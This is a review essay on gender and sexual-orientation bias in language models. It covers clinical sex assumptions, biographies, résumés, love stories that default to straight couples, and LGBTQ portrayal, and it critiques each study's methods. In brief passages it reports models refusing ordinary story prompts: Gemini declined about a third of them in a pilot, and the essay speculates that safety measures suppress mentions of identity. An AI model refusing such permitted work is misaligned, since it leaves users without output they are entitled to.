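*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested which sex models choose for human characters when the prompt doesn't ask about their jobs. The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of patients whose symptoms gave no clue to their sex. Four models had to answer "male" or "female" ten times for each description. At a temperature of 0.5, GPT-4o mini answered "female" 70% of the time, DeepSeek 61%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%.

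Medical specialty affected the answers most. All four models always made the psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology patients female and the urology patients male. In the paper's results, every cardiology patient is also male, but in its discussion they are frequently female, so the cardiology finding isn't reliable until this contradiction is resolved.

Each model's 500 answers also come from only 50 cases. These cover 44 specialties, so most specialties have a single patient. A result of "100% female" in psychiatry may mean that each model gave the same answer ten times about one person. Tsintsiper and colleagues calculate their margins of error from all 500 answers rather than from the 50 patients, so the true uncertainty must be larger.

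When the models could also decline to answer, they often avoided choosing a gender, as they did with the animals. GPT-4o mini declined every time, Claude in 84% of cases, Gemini in 80% and DeepSeek in 58%.

Researchers could find out which difference between these tasks matters most by changing one thing at a time with the same model. They might ask for stories about a nurse, a bear, and a bear who works as a nurse, with and without a request for a name. If the bear were female only when it worked as a nurse, the occupation would be the main influence on the character's gender.

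### Warm women and sporty men

Chen and colleagues counted characters by gender, but a model could write equal numbers of women and men and still describe them differently. Mickel and colleagues studied these descriptions by comparing biographies where the prompt asked for a woman or a man with biographies where the model chose the gender.

For each occupation, they generated texts without a specified gender until they had at least 100 about women and 100 about men. They then listed the words that were significantly more common for one gender than the other, excluding pronouns. They did the same for texts with a specified gender. The resulting four lists per occupation can show whether the model uses similar words for women it chose to write about and women it was told to write about.

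To compare two lists, Mickel and colleagues represent each word as an embedding and measure how far it is from the closest word in the other list:

d(A, B) = average over the words a in A of the smallest value of 1 − cos(a, b), for b in B

The distance is 0 if every word in A also appears in B. The bias score of a list S is the difference between two such distances:

Score(S) = d(S, specified women) − d(S, specified men)

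If the distinctive words for female lawyers averaged a distance of 0.30 from the list for specified women and 0.45 from the list for specified men, the score would be 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15. A negative score means the words are closer to the women's list. If the model described female and male lawyers alike, both groups would get about the same score.

The scores differed in all three models, and the differences were statistically significant. When a model chose the gender itself, its lists for women were closer to those for specified women, and its lists for men were closer to those for specified men. So a model doesn't need the word "woman" in the prompt to write the way it writes about women, because it also does so when it chooses a woman itself.

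Words about care, empathy, nurturing, mental health, the environment and appearance mostly distinguished women. Sports words divided completely by gender, with basketball and golf associated with men and activities such as yoga with women. Contrary to the usual stereotype, words about family were more distinctive of men. In a later summary of the work, Mickel and colleagues give "compassionate" and "empathetic" as typical of the groups of words that appear mainly with women.

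More women in the output can therefore mean more stereotyped text overall. In a hypothetical example, a model describes 30% of its female engineers and 10% of its male ones as nurturing. If 20 of 100 engineers are women, it describes 14 engineers as nurturing, 6 of them women. If 80 are women, it describes 26 as nurturing, 24 of them women. The number of female engineers described as nurturing quadruples, even though the model is no more biased in how it describes any given woman.

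Mickel and colleagues also report that the association grew stronger between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, by 100% for occupations such as software engineer and chef. The score depends on which words distinguish women from men, and a word can do that even if it appears in only a small share of the biographies. The increase therefore doesn't mean that twice as many biographies contain stereotypes.

Some of their interpretations are also more debatable than their measurements. They count words such as "resilience" as harmful because praising people for enduring hardship caused by unfair institutions can imply that overcoming it is their own responsibility. That's a serious argument about public debate, but it's less clear that it applies to a biography of one imaginary plumber, since biographies inevitably focus on what an individual did. The argument is strongest where the model praises women for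 resilience and men for expertise in the same career.

Mickel and colleagues left out any occupation where women or men made up less than 10% of the texts, so their method provides little evidence about jobs where the model nearly always picks one gender. It also provides no evidence about nonbinary people, who appeared too rarely to analyse.

### Who takes charge

Research on human-written reference letters has long distinguished agentic language, which presents someone as assertive and in charge, from communal language, which presents them as warm and helpful. Both are complimentary, but an employer looking for a manager may prefer the agentic kind.

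Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, had GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B write biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters, using 5,400 prompts that specified the person's gender and race. Counting words from a list of agentic and communal terms classified only 47% of sentences correctly, so they trained a small language model, which was 92% accurate. They scored each text by subtracting the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones.

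All three models wrote about men in more agentic language than women. In Mistral's reviews, for example, male professors scored 7 to 8 points higher than female professors of the same race, whether they were white, Black or Asian. Every sentence counts as either agentic or communal, so a gap of 8 points means that about 4 sentences in every 100 change from communal to agentic. Readers wouldn't notice that in a single review, but it could matter across the thousands of letters that people now draft with chatbots.

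Race added to the difference. In reviews by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, Black women had the least agentic language of any group.

Wan and Chang conclude that models are more biased than human writers. For professors, they support this with real student reviews. They couldn't find a public collection of human-written reference letters, so they used letters that a language model had written from detailed biographies. The reference letter comparison is therefore between two ways of prompting a model. It suggests that a model may rely less on gender when it has facts about the person.

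### Younger women with less experience

Stereotypes can also affect details that look neutral, such as a graduation date. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for people with women's and men's names in 54 occupations. They matched the names for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest, so that a "Dorothy" wouldn't seem older than a "Jason" because of her name.

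On average, the women were 1.6 years younger than the men in the same occupation, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. When the model picked the name and gender itself, the men were again older, by 1.3 years. Women were also younger than the applicants in résumés without a name, and men were older, so the model shifts both genders away from the applicant it writes when no name is given.

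This doesn't reflect the US workforce, where Guilbeault and colleagues found no clear age difference between women and men. They couldn't check individual occupations because the census doesn't publish ages by gender at that level. Career breaks might make a small gap in experience realistic, but not a gap in age.

When the researchers had the model score the résumés from 1 to 100, older applicants did better, and age helped men more than women. Young women scored higher than young men. Men gained only 0.04 points more than women per year of age, or 1.2 points over 30 years, which is much less than the paper's emphasis suggests. A one-point difference could still decide who makes a shortlist if an employer ranks hundreds of similar applicants by score alone.

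By contrast, gender made little difference to pay in the profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected. Three of the four models typically gave women and men in the same job identical salaries, and Gemini's median gap was $750. The real gap across the occupations they could compare was $7,592. Van der Linden and colleagues think the models treat salary as a property of the job rather than of the person. Age and graduation date are more obviously properties of the person, which may be why gender affects them. The two studies used different models and prompts, but a single model might well vary age by gender while giving women and men the same pay.

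Stating a patient's sex can also change the diagnoses a model suggests. Tsintsiper and colleagues gave the models male and female versions of each of their 50 cases and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. The cases were meant to have the same initial diagnoses for both sexes. Yet at a temperature of 0.5, the two lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% of cases for DeepSeek and Gemini, 66% for Claude and 78% for GPT-4o mini.

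Some of those differences probably have nothing to do with sex. A higher temperature makes any two answers differ more, and the lists did become less alike as the temperature rose, especially for GPT-4o mini. Tsintsiper and colleagues reduced this problem by combining ten answers for each version, but they didn't measure how much two combined lists differ when the patient is the same man both times. Without that measurement, we can't tell how much of the 58% to 78% is bias.

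## Do models assume that couples are heterosexual?

Studies that counted the couples in models' love stories found that nearly all were a man and a woman. The models were all released in 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a similar count for a model released in 2026.

### Love stories from 2023

The largest count comes from Shieh and colleagues, who collected 500,000 texts from five models. Eight of their prompts asked for a very short story about two "American romantic partners" in situations such as going on a date, splitting their finances or moving to a new city. These prompts produced 40,000 of the texts, and more than 97% of the couples in them were a man and a woman.

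For comparison, the researchers used the US Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey from 2021. The survey asked people about their own orientation, not about their partners, so they had to convert its answers into couples:

| Answer in the survey | Share of adults | Share after dropping other answers | Couples it stands for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 88.3% | 94.4% | A woman and a man |
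| Gay or lesbian | 3.3% | 3.5% | Two women or two men (1.75% each) |
| Something else | 1.9% | 2.0% | A nonbinary person with a woman, a man or another nonbinary person (0.67% each) |

Among couples other than a man and a woman, the median representation ratio was highest for two women, at 0.28, and lowest for two nonbinary people, at 0.04. At these ratios, about one love story in 200 was about two women (0.28 × 1.75%), and about one in 3,700 was about two nonbinary people.

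The conversion is rough. It drops everyone who answered "bisexual" or "I don't know", about 6.5% of the sample, because pronouns can't show that a character is bisexual. Some bisexual people have same-sex partners and many don't, so including them could move the reference either way. "Something else" is an answer about orientation rather than gender, so the figures for nonbinary couples are little better than a guess. But the result for two women doesn't depend on an exact reference, since halving it would only raise the ratio from 0.28 to 0.56.

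The models hardly ever stated an orientation in words either. In the 500,000 texts, the researchers found nine stories that described someone as "gay" and none that used "lesbian" or "bisexual". The straight couples also tended to have traditional roles. The man had the dominant role, such as paying the bill, in 66% of the stories about unequal finances that paired a man with a woman.

Shieh and colleagues note in their later summary that these five models were the most advanced their companies offered in late 2023, so the figures may not describe current models.

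In *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, Gillespie (2024) ran a smaller test in which people read every story. In March and April 2023, Gillespie gave the same prompts 50 times each to ChatGPT, Google's Bard and two modes of Microsoft's Bing AI. One prompt asked for a story in which two people meet, fall in love and live happily ever after. Another was about two people who want to get married even though their parents object.

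| Couple | Falling in love | Parents object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A man and a woman | 177 | 125 |
| Presumably a man and a woman | 20 | 46 |
| Impossible to tell | 0 | 28 |
| Queer | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 198 | 200 |

The "presumably" row is for stories that resembled the straight ones except that at least one partner had no gendered pronoun. In one example, Alex, a software engineer, falls in love with Lena, a graphic designer. Alex could be a woman, so Gillespie kept such stories separate to avoid making the assumption under study.

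In Shieh and colleagues' reference data, 5.6% of couples aren't a man and a woman. At that rate, about 11 of the 198 love stories would have been about queer couples, but only one was. Gillespie used a single account and doesn't present the counts as precise estimates, though a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The only queer couple in the second set was also the only one whose parents objected to the partners' sexuality.

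The pattern may not be limited to English. In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2024) had models write stories in Swedish and English and found that the models often treated dominant identities as the default. They also suggest that models' safety measures may treat any discussion of identity as inappropriate. If so, models sometimes leave out sexual orientation because of these measures.

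### The nurse and "his partner"

These counts come from prompts that don't suggest a same-sex couple. Rios-Sialer tested how much a small hint changes the result. Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the love-story prompt about a nurse, along with the first words of its answer, a technique called prefilling. The model then continued from "At the altar, the nurse and", either on its own or followed by "his partner", "her partner" or "their partner".

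Each condition had 201 stories, including one generated by choosing the most likely token at every step. Three other models (Claude Opus, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then answered four yes-or-no questions about each story. The scores below are the average share of "yes" answers.

| Opening words | Nurse is a man | Nurse is a woman | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
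| None | 0.017 | 0.726 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 0.023 | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.033 |
| … "his partner" | 0.867 | 0.116 | 0.683 | 0.199 |
| … "her partner" | 0.007 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.007 |
| … "their partner" | 0.035 | 0.791 | 0.899 | 0.007 |

The judges found no same-sex couple in the 201 stories that Claude wrote without being given any opening words. The nurse was almost always called Sarah, and the man she loved was Marcus. A model that wrote same-sex couples 2% of the time would produce none in 201 stories only about once in 60 attempts, so Claude's true rate was probably below 2%.

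Claude usually took "their" in "their partner" to refer to the couple and wrote the story of Sarah and Marcus again. The phrase could also have introduced a nurse who goes by "they".

"Her partner" had little effect because the default nurse was already a woman in love with a man. But after "his partner", about a fifth of the couples were same-sex. Rios-Sialer concludes that the model associates male nurses with same-sex relationships, which would fit a stereotype about men in nursing.

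This result looks less strange beside a survey of health workers that Rios-Sialer cites, in which 41.8% of male nurses and 12.0% of female nurses identified as lesbian, gay or bisexual. The participants chose to take part, and many bisexual people have a different-sex partner, so these figures are upper limits on the share of nurses with same-sex partners. Claude's same-sex score is about half the survey figure for male nurses but only about a seventeenth of it for female nurses. On this comparison, the near absence of women who love women is more striking than the number of gay men.

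Another explanation for the asymmetry is that Claude keeps parts of its usual story when the pronoun changes. Its typical nurse is a woman who falls in love with Marcus. If "his" makes the nurse a man and Marcus stays in the story, the couple becomes two men, even if Claude doesn't associate nursing with being gay. A researcher could test this by repeating the experiment with an electrician, whom models usually write as a man. If the electrician typically has a girlfriend who stays in the story, "her partner" should lead to couples of two women, which a stereotype about male nurses would not predict.

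In nine of the stories that began with "his partner", the judges as a group still read the nurse as a woman. One story starts with "the nurse and his partner, Marcus", which describes two men. Later in the same sentence, Marcus is a former patient, and Sarah is the exhausted nurse who once sat with him because he was afraid. By the end, Sarah and Marcus are the newlyweds, and "his" no longer fits the nurse. In another story, the couple remember quiet mornings "before her 6 AM shift", with "her uniforms draped over the chair".

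Most of the continuations kept the nurse male, but the nine exceptions are revealing because Claude abandoned correct grammar to return to a female nurse with a male partner. In the story that names Marcus as the nurse's partner, Claude undid a same-sex couple it had just written.

The experiment covers one model from October 2024 and one occupation. The prompt also asked for a "realistic" story with a "grounded and authentic" tone, which may make typical couples more likely. Repeating the experiment without those words would show how much effect they have.

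Another weak point is that the judges disagreed. After "his partner", Claude Opus labeled 16% of the stories as showing a same-sex couple and Gemini labeled 24%. After "her partner", Gemini counted three same-sex couples, GPT-5 one and Opus none, so the true number could be zero. The judges even disagreed about the most likely story without any opening words, in which Sarah works in intensive care and agrees to move in with Marcus. GPT-5 labeled it as not showing a different-sex couple, and Gemini labeled the nurse as not a woman, perhaps because the story never calls Sarah a nurse.

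The questions also had no category for some couples. In one of the printed stories, Maya's partner is Jordan, a student nurse who goes by "they", so the couple is neither clearly same-sex nor clearly different-sex. A person could read all 201 stories from one condition in a few hours and settle most of these cases.

### Recognising a couple in a dialogue

A model can also overlook a same-sex couple in a text that someone else wrote. *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* tested this with film dialogues between a man and a woman. The researchers replaced the speakers' names and asked three small models (two versions of Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral 7B) to choose the relationship from 13 options, including siblings and opponents. They counted "lovers", "spouse" and "courtship" as romantic. To test the effect of gender, they used 271 dialogues without words such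 as "sir" or "father" that would reveal a speaker's gender.

The main measure was recall, the share of romances that a model recognised. When the speakers were called "X" and "Y", Llama 2 7B recognised 69% of the romances. With real names, it recognised the same conversations as romantic most often when one name was a woman's and the other a man's, less often with two women's names, and least often with two men's. The other two models showed similar patterns, but they recognised only 30% and 20% of the romances even without names.

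Recall depended on whether the two names suggested different genders. Giving the woman's lines to a man and the man's lines to a woman barely affected it. Screenwriters may write women's and men's lines differently, so the changed names could have made the dialogues sound unnatural, but this probably doesn't explain the result.

The researchers trained a simple classifier to guess a name's gender from Llama 2 7B's internal representation of the name. The classifier was right 99.9% of the time for white names but no better than chance for Asian names. The gap in recall between pairs of women's names and mixed-gender pairs was also smaller for Asian names, as expected if the gap was caused by the model inferring gender from names.

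The especially low recall for two men may have a second cause. When one speaker was called "X" and the other had a white person's name, Llama 2 7B recognised 69% of the romances if the name was a woman's and 64% if it was a man's. The model seems to associate women with romance in general, which would lower recall for two men even without a bias against same-sex couples.

The test set contained no romantic dialogues between people of the same gender, so the models were tested only on straight couples' conversations with the names changed. Real conversations between two men in love might contain other clues. Some gap is also defensible. If the only evidence is that two people are talking affectionately, romance is less likely when both are men, because most men's partners are women. A model that uses this fact will make fewer mistakes overall, but its remaining mistakes will fall mostly on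 same-sex couples, whose relationships it will repeatedly label as friendships.

### When a model has to name an orientation

Some tests, unlike the love stories, produce many LGBTQ+ characters. When Amidei and colleagues had models invent people from personality questionnaires, most of those people were heterosexual, but GPT-4o made 30% of them LGBTQ+. It also made 29% nonbinary, so these may largely be the same people.

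*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, with what it calls explicit prompts, several models gave people minority sexual orientations more often than real-world statistics would suggest. In response to neutral prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described 46% of people as homosexual, 54% as bisexual and none as heterosexual. The answers also varied with ethnicity and gender. Cohere's Command R+ described 90% of white people as heterosexual but only 28% of Black people, and 74% of men but only 38% of women.

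The difference between the tasks may explain the contradiction. A story can include a heterosexual couple without naming their orientation, but these other tests record orientation as a label. Because writers seldom label anyone heterosexual, a model trained on their texts may associate naming an orientation with being gay or bisexual. Giving the same model both tasks would test this explanation. If it is right, a model could make many of the people in its profiles bisexual and still write almost only straight love stories.

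### What share would be fair?

Most couples in any country are a man and a woman, so a model isn't biased just because it mostly writes such couples. Equal numbers of women and men are a plausible standard for characters, but few people would expect half of all love stories to be about same-sex couples.

Near-zero variety in couples is much harder to defend. By Shieh and colleagues' conversion, 5.6% of couples are not a man and a woman. Rios-Sialer cites a Gallup finding that 9.3% of American adults identified as LGBTQ+ in 2024, and estimates that at most 16% of nurses' couples are same-sex. These figures measure different things, and the 16% is deliberately high, but all of them are far above one story in 198 or none in 201.

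A straight couple is always the most likely kind, so a model guessing the genders of a real couple, as in the film dialogues, should always guess a man and a woman. The same reasoning doesn't justify making the couple straight in every story, because a story about invented people has no correct answer to guess. Each story might seem fine by itself, but a model that always writes the most likely couple turns a majority of 94% into one of 100%.

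A more practical objection is that people who want a gay love story can ask for one. Gillespie reports that asking for two men in love worked every time. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of real prompts, classified about half of the fiction requests as fan fiction, in which users can name the exact pairing they want. Defaults matter less for those requests, so audits whose prompts don't specify the couple cover only some of the ways people use these tools.

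Gillespie answers that asking for gay couples solves only half of the problem. Seeing them in ordinary stories also matters for people who would never request them, much as Black characters on one television channel don't remove the need for them on others. People also tend to accept the first good-enough result a tool gives them. This argument is strongest for stories that reach an audience, such as a bedtime story or a school exercise, because the audience didn't write the prompt.

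People who agree that the share of queer characters should be higher may still disagree about how high. Gillespie asks whether it should follow American or global figures and doubts that any answer could satisfy everyone, since some people want more queer characters and others want fewer. Shieh and colleagues treat the population share as a minimum, because making up for past neglect would require exceeding it. Rios-Sialer doubts that visibility is always welcome, because minorities sometimes prefer to go unnoticed for their own protection.

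These disagreements don't affect the verdict on the models tested so far, whose rates of same-sex couples are below every proposed figure except zero. They would matter for a model that made 4% of its couples same-sex. Reliably distinguishing that rate from 5.6% would take about 1,500 stories, and people would still disagree about whether the difference was a fault.

Users can't check this from their own experience. If 200 people had each asked for one of Gillespie's love stories, nearly all would have received one about a straight couple and had no reason to think about it. The one person who received a story about two men might have been pleased, thought it was a mistake, or seen it as proof of a political agenda.

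## How do models portray LGBTQ people?

Models seldom write about gay, trans or nonbinary people unless a prompt asks for them. Even then, the portrayal may be insulting, or it may be friendly but repetitive, with every gay man given an aunt who doesn't understand him. A model may also lose track of a character's identity, for example by switching their pronoun from "they" to "she".

Researchers need different tests for these failures. A toxicity score can detect an insult, but it wouldn't flag a thousand kind stories that share one plot. Comparing the plots would reveal the repetition but miss a wrong pronoun in a rewritten email. Fixing one failure can also worsen another. A model that never mentioned a gay man's boyfriend would avoid stock plots about being gay, but readers would no longer know that he was gay.

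### Unflattering words

One way to look for hostility is to see which words a model attaches to a group. In *QueerGen*, Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink (2026) wrote ten unfinished sentences, such as "The cousin was hired as a" and "The cousin is seen as a". They varied the noun ("cousin", "neighbor", "employee") and either left it unlabeled or put one of 30 labels in front of it. Twenty of the labels were queer, such as "lesbian" and "genderfluid", and ten were not, such as "straight" and "cisgender". This gave 100 sentences without a label and 3,000 with one. Fourteen models then each completed every sentence with a single word.

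How queer subjects fared depended on the type of model:

| Type of model | Examples | Sentiment of the added words | Toxicity of the sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masked models, which fill in a missing word | BERT, RoBERTa | Mostly negative, and lowest for queer subjects | Higher with a label, and usually highest with a queer one |
| Openly available text generators | Llama 3, Gemma 3, DeepSeek R1 | Slightly positive, with no consistent order | Low, with small differences in both directions |
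| Closed commercial text generators | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Fairly even, though Gemini's words were negative for subjects without a label | Higher without a label |

BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, and people don't use them to write stories, so the worst results are weak evidence about chatbots. The three types of model also differ in age and size, which could explain the pattern just as well as differences in how they process text.

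Sosto and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain why the commercial models produced more toxic sentences about people without a label. This would fit their finding that these models used a narrower vocabulary for queer subjects, which could reflect more cautious wording. But each model completed only 100 sentences without a label, compared with 2,000 about queer subjects, so a few rude words could have produced the difference.

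Averages can also hide a lack of neutrality. GPT-4o's completions for queer subjects scored highest for both positive and negative regard, so they were the least neutral. Some of the test sentences are about how people are perceived, so a model that completes "The transgender neighbor is seen as a" with "threat" may be describing other people's prejudice. Sosto and colleagues add that less biased words were often among a model's five most likely answers, so recording only the first may exaggerate the bias.

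In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) compared models' descriptions of society's views with the models' own writing. They used a social psychology theory that describes stereotypes by warmth (how friendly and sincere a group seems) and competence (how capable and confident it seems). Earlier research had linked low scores on both to contempt, harassment and neglect.

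In 2024, 97 people and three older models rated how society sees seven groups. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 ranked the groups much as people did, with nonbinary and bisexual people doing badly, but gave everyone higher scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash followed a different pattern. Ostrow and Lopez also asked for words that describe each group. These were the most frequent answers:

| Group | People's answers | GPT-3.5's answers |
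| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonbinary people | Confused, weird, brave, lost, weak | Inclusive, diverse, empathetic, courageous, progressive |
| Bisexual people | Confused, kind, insecure, promiscuous, indecisive | Fluid, diverse, inclusive, open-minded, misunderstood |
| Gay men | Flamboyant, weak, kind, loud, outgoing | Creative, resilient, stylish, empathetic, diverse |
| Lesbians | Masculine, strong, manly, butch, loving | Empathetic, resilient, strong, confident, diverse |
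| Heterosexual people | Normal, strong, natural, competitive, conservative | Traditional, conservative, trustworthy, friendly, honest |

GPT-3.5 replaced nearly all the insults with compliments, but many of the compliments were about belonging to a minority, such as "diverse", which it used for all four LGBTQ groups.

The question was about society's views, so a model that answers "misunderstood" may be right. The stories and descriptions that Ostrow and Lopez collected are better evidence of how models portray people. GPT-3.5's most distinctive words for men included "dragon" and "courage". Nonbinary, bisexual and lesbian characters more often faced hardship. Villagers condemned one bisexual character as "a deviant", and "whispers and sideways glances" followed a nonbinary one. The villagers' words could raise a story's toxicity score even if the narrator sympathises with the character.

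Ostrow and Lopez turned off the models' safety settings for these tests because Gemini had refused about a third of the prompts in a pilot. A user with the normal settings might have received a refusal instead of a story.

### Kind stories with the same plot

Newer models seem to avoid open hostility in love stories. Lai (2026), in *Safe but scripted*, gave ten prompts about everyday romance to GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Each prompt had three versions, about two women, two men, or a woman and a man, so the models wrote 120 texts in total. Lai first checked the texts for overt bias, such as treating a couple's relationship as less serious, and found none.

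Lai then compared the themes and found a different script for each kind of couple. The script was "Emotional Haven" for two women, "Future Builders" for two men, and a traditional "Default Template" for a woman and a man. Lai calls this second-order bias because each story is acceptable by itself, and the stereotype appears only when someone compares the stories.

Close reading of a small sample is a good way to discover patterns that nobody had thought to count, but it can't show how common they are. Each model wrote only ten stories about two women, one per prompt, so it's hard to separate a model's habits from chance. The absence of overt bias in the sample also doesn't rule out such bias in the models' other stories. If 3.7% of stories about same-sex couples were hostile, a sample of 80 would still contain none about one time in 20.

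A follow-up study could hide the names and pronouns in a few hundred new stories and ask readers to guess which of the three kinds of couple each story is about. Random guesses would be right a third of the time. If readers did much better than that, the scripts would be real and noticeable.

Even then, the scripts might come from stereotypes about gender rather than about gay people. Mickel and colleagues found that models use more words about care and empathy for women, so a story may contain more of these words simply because both characters are women. Stories about two female flatmates would help to test this. If models portrayed the flatmates' relationship as an emotional haven too, the script would have little to do with lesbians.

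Ghosal and colleagues studied repetition on a much larger scale. They gave models short prompts about five ordinary situations: renting a home, seeing a doctor, talking to a friend, dealing with a problem at work and getting a letter of recommendation. The prompts stated one person's identity but let the model choose what to talk about.

The first version of the study, from 2025, tested four hypotheses: that texts about queer people would contain more words such as "inclusive", mention identity more often, include more conflict over it, and cover different topics. The results broadly supported all four. For example, when a user asked about work, Llama 3.1 8B played "a man" as an engineer at a heavy machinery factory and "a queer man" as a librarian at a "super inclusive" community centre.

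Ghosal and colleagues counted references to identity by having a second model answer yes-or-no questions about each text. Differences between identities were largest when a model spoke as the person with the stated identity. When models played patients, the second model found a reference to the patient's gender or sexuality 42 to 81 percentage points more often if the patient was queer. The gap was 6 to 55 points when they played the doctor.

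Many of the medical conversations with queer patients turned to sexual health or transition. Real patients call this "trans broken arm syndrome", because a trans person who comes in with a broken arm may get questions about hormones. Such a narrow portrayal could cause practical harm if a chatbot does the same and fails to deal with the problem the patient came about.

The judge in that version was itself a small Llama model. For a 2026 revision, Ghosal and colleagues tested newer models, deleted the identity words from the texts and used other methods. One of these, a simple program that looked only at which words a text contained, recognised queer texts more reliably than the other methods in 18 of 20 combinations of model and situation.

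They also measured how much the topics differed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

δ = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the shares of each topic in two groups' texts, M is their average, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another. With logarithms to base 2, δ is 0 if both groups discuss the same topics equally often and 1 if they have no topics in common. Suppose half of gay men's holiday chats are about family conflict and half about travel, while for other men the split is 10% to 90%. Then δ is about 0.15.

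Texts about queer people differed significantly both from texts about people with no label and from texts about people labelled "straight" or "cis", so having a label didn't fully explain the difference.

With 18,600 texts for each model and situation, even a small difference can be statistically significant, and the divergence scores can't be compared between models or situations. A test with human raters gives a better idea of what a reader would notice. Three LGBTQ raters read each of 204 texts from Gemma 3 and 204 from Llama 3.3, with the identity words removed, and judged whether the person described was queer. Ghosal and colleagues estimate that the identity was still evident in 38% of Gemma's texts about queer people and 74% of Llama's.

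That estimate assumes that raters who see no clue guess "queer" half the time, and it counts the midpoint of the scale as "queer". The fitted model also implies that about 87% of ratings for Llama's queer texts were "queer" or the midpoint, compared with 29% for its other texts. For Gemma, the figures were about 69% and 46%, so Gemma's characters were much harder to tell apart.

Some difference is realistic because, as Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge, queer people do face more conflict over their identity. But nobody in these studies collected holiday conversations from real gay and straight people as a baseline for how often the subject comes up. Models do seem able to avoid the problem, since the recommendation letters they wrote covered nearly the same topics for everyone. But a recommendation letter leaves less room to change the subject than a chat with a friend does.

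In an example from *Queer People are People First* (2023), a model described an accomplished figure known for business. When the prompt called the person a lesbian woman, the model wrote less about business and more about philanthropy and promoting inclusivity.

Language models might make queer characters less alike if they wrote them the way novelists and screenwriters do. *The queer Hero versus the Fool bias of the queer trait* (2026) used ratings of characters from television, film and literature, and found that characters whom audiences saw as queer were more multifaceted than those they saw as straight. The ratings also showed a bias in human-written fiction, as more heroic characters tended to be straight.

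### Nonbinary and trans characters

In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT for stories about a person buying a car, going through college, applying for a job or having unspecified "experiences". They repeated the prompts with "man", "woman" and "non-binary person" in place of "person", and ran each prompt ten times, producing 40 stories for each kind of character.

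ChatGPT consistently used "they" for the 40 nonbinary characters and named 33 of them Alex, Taylor, Jordan or Jamie. Their problems were often about being nonbinary, and misgendering was mentioned 13 times. Male characters struggled with unemployment, and female characters with money. In one story, a nonbinary character named Jordan likes a car that can meet diverse needs because it is "a reflection of their fluid identity".

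Some themes in these stories aren't specific to nonbinary characters. "Resilience" came up 21 times for nonbinary characters, 27 times for women and 16 times for men. A researcher who read only the nonbinary stories could easily have mistaken this theme for a bias in how ChatGPT portrays nonbinary people.

When the prompt said only "a person", ChatGPT used "she" in 22 stories, "he" in 15 and no pronoun in three. It never used "they". In this sample, nonbinary characters therefore appeared only when the prompt asked for them, and the stories were then often about their identity. Gaba and colleagues also interviewed 25 people, and the nonbinary and trans participants described some of ChatGPT's responses as condescending or stereotypical.

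Nonbinary characters were also scarce in the larger collection of stories from 2023, appearing at about a tenth of their share of the US population. Shieh and colleagues found no instance of "transwoman" or "transman" in the 500,000 texts, but this is limited evidence that trans characters were absent. The usual spelling is two words, and a story can include a trans woman without saying that she is trans.

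Hafner and colleagues measured how closely models tie gender to sex by giving them sentence openings about ten sex characteristics, such as "The person who has a uterus is". They compare two cases by subtracting the logarithm of one probability from the logarithm of the other. If a model gives "a woman" a probability of 2% after an opening about estrogen and 0.5% after one about testosterone, the difference is log(0.02) − log(0.005), or about 1.4. It would be 0 if the hormone didn't affect the probability.

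The overall score is higher the more strongly a model prefers "a man" after male characteristics and "a woman" after female ones. It ranged from 0.42 for the smallest model to 3.22 for Mixtral 8x7B, one of the largest. No model ever ranked "transgender", "nonbinary" or a similar term above both "a man" and "a woman".

Most people with a uterus are women, and a good predictor of text will learn this, so a strong association between the two isn't entirely a mistake. It becomes dangerous when a model applies it to everyone. Hafner and colleagues warn that a model might misgender users or misdiagnose patients because of wrong assumptions about their bodies. Their test doesn't show how often this would happen, because it covers pretrained models rather than finished assistants and never gives the model a patient's stated gender.

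Hafner and colleagues also measured how likely the models were to finish the same sentences with random nouns, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse". Google's largest T5 model gave "transgender", "nonbinary" and three similar terms lower probabilities than a typical noun from this set. In that model, "The person who has testosterone is windscreen" was more likely than the same sentence ending in "nonbinary". Mixtral also gave lower probabilities to "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit", a term that some Indigenous North Americans use. Rare words generally get low probabilities, but these results are harder to excuse because the identity terms should still be more likely than nouns that make no sense in the sentence.

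Another part of the study found associations closer to hostility. Compared with openings about "a man", openings such as "The person who is transgender has" shifted most of the larger models towards mental illnesses more than physical ones. Some of this may reflect real differences in health or the many texts that discuss them. Other associations are clearly spurious. For example, GPT-2 gave coronavirus a lower probability for every trans and nonbinary term.

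### When a rewrite changes someone's gender

A model can also misgender a real person when a user asks it to rework an email. *ProText* tests this with 640 short texts by 100 English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States. Each text is about someone identified by a name, an occupation, a title such as "Mrs" or a family word such as "husband". The texts use "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun for that person. Many resemble ordinary messages, with slang, emojis and run-on sentences.

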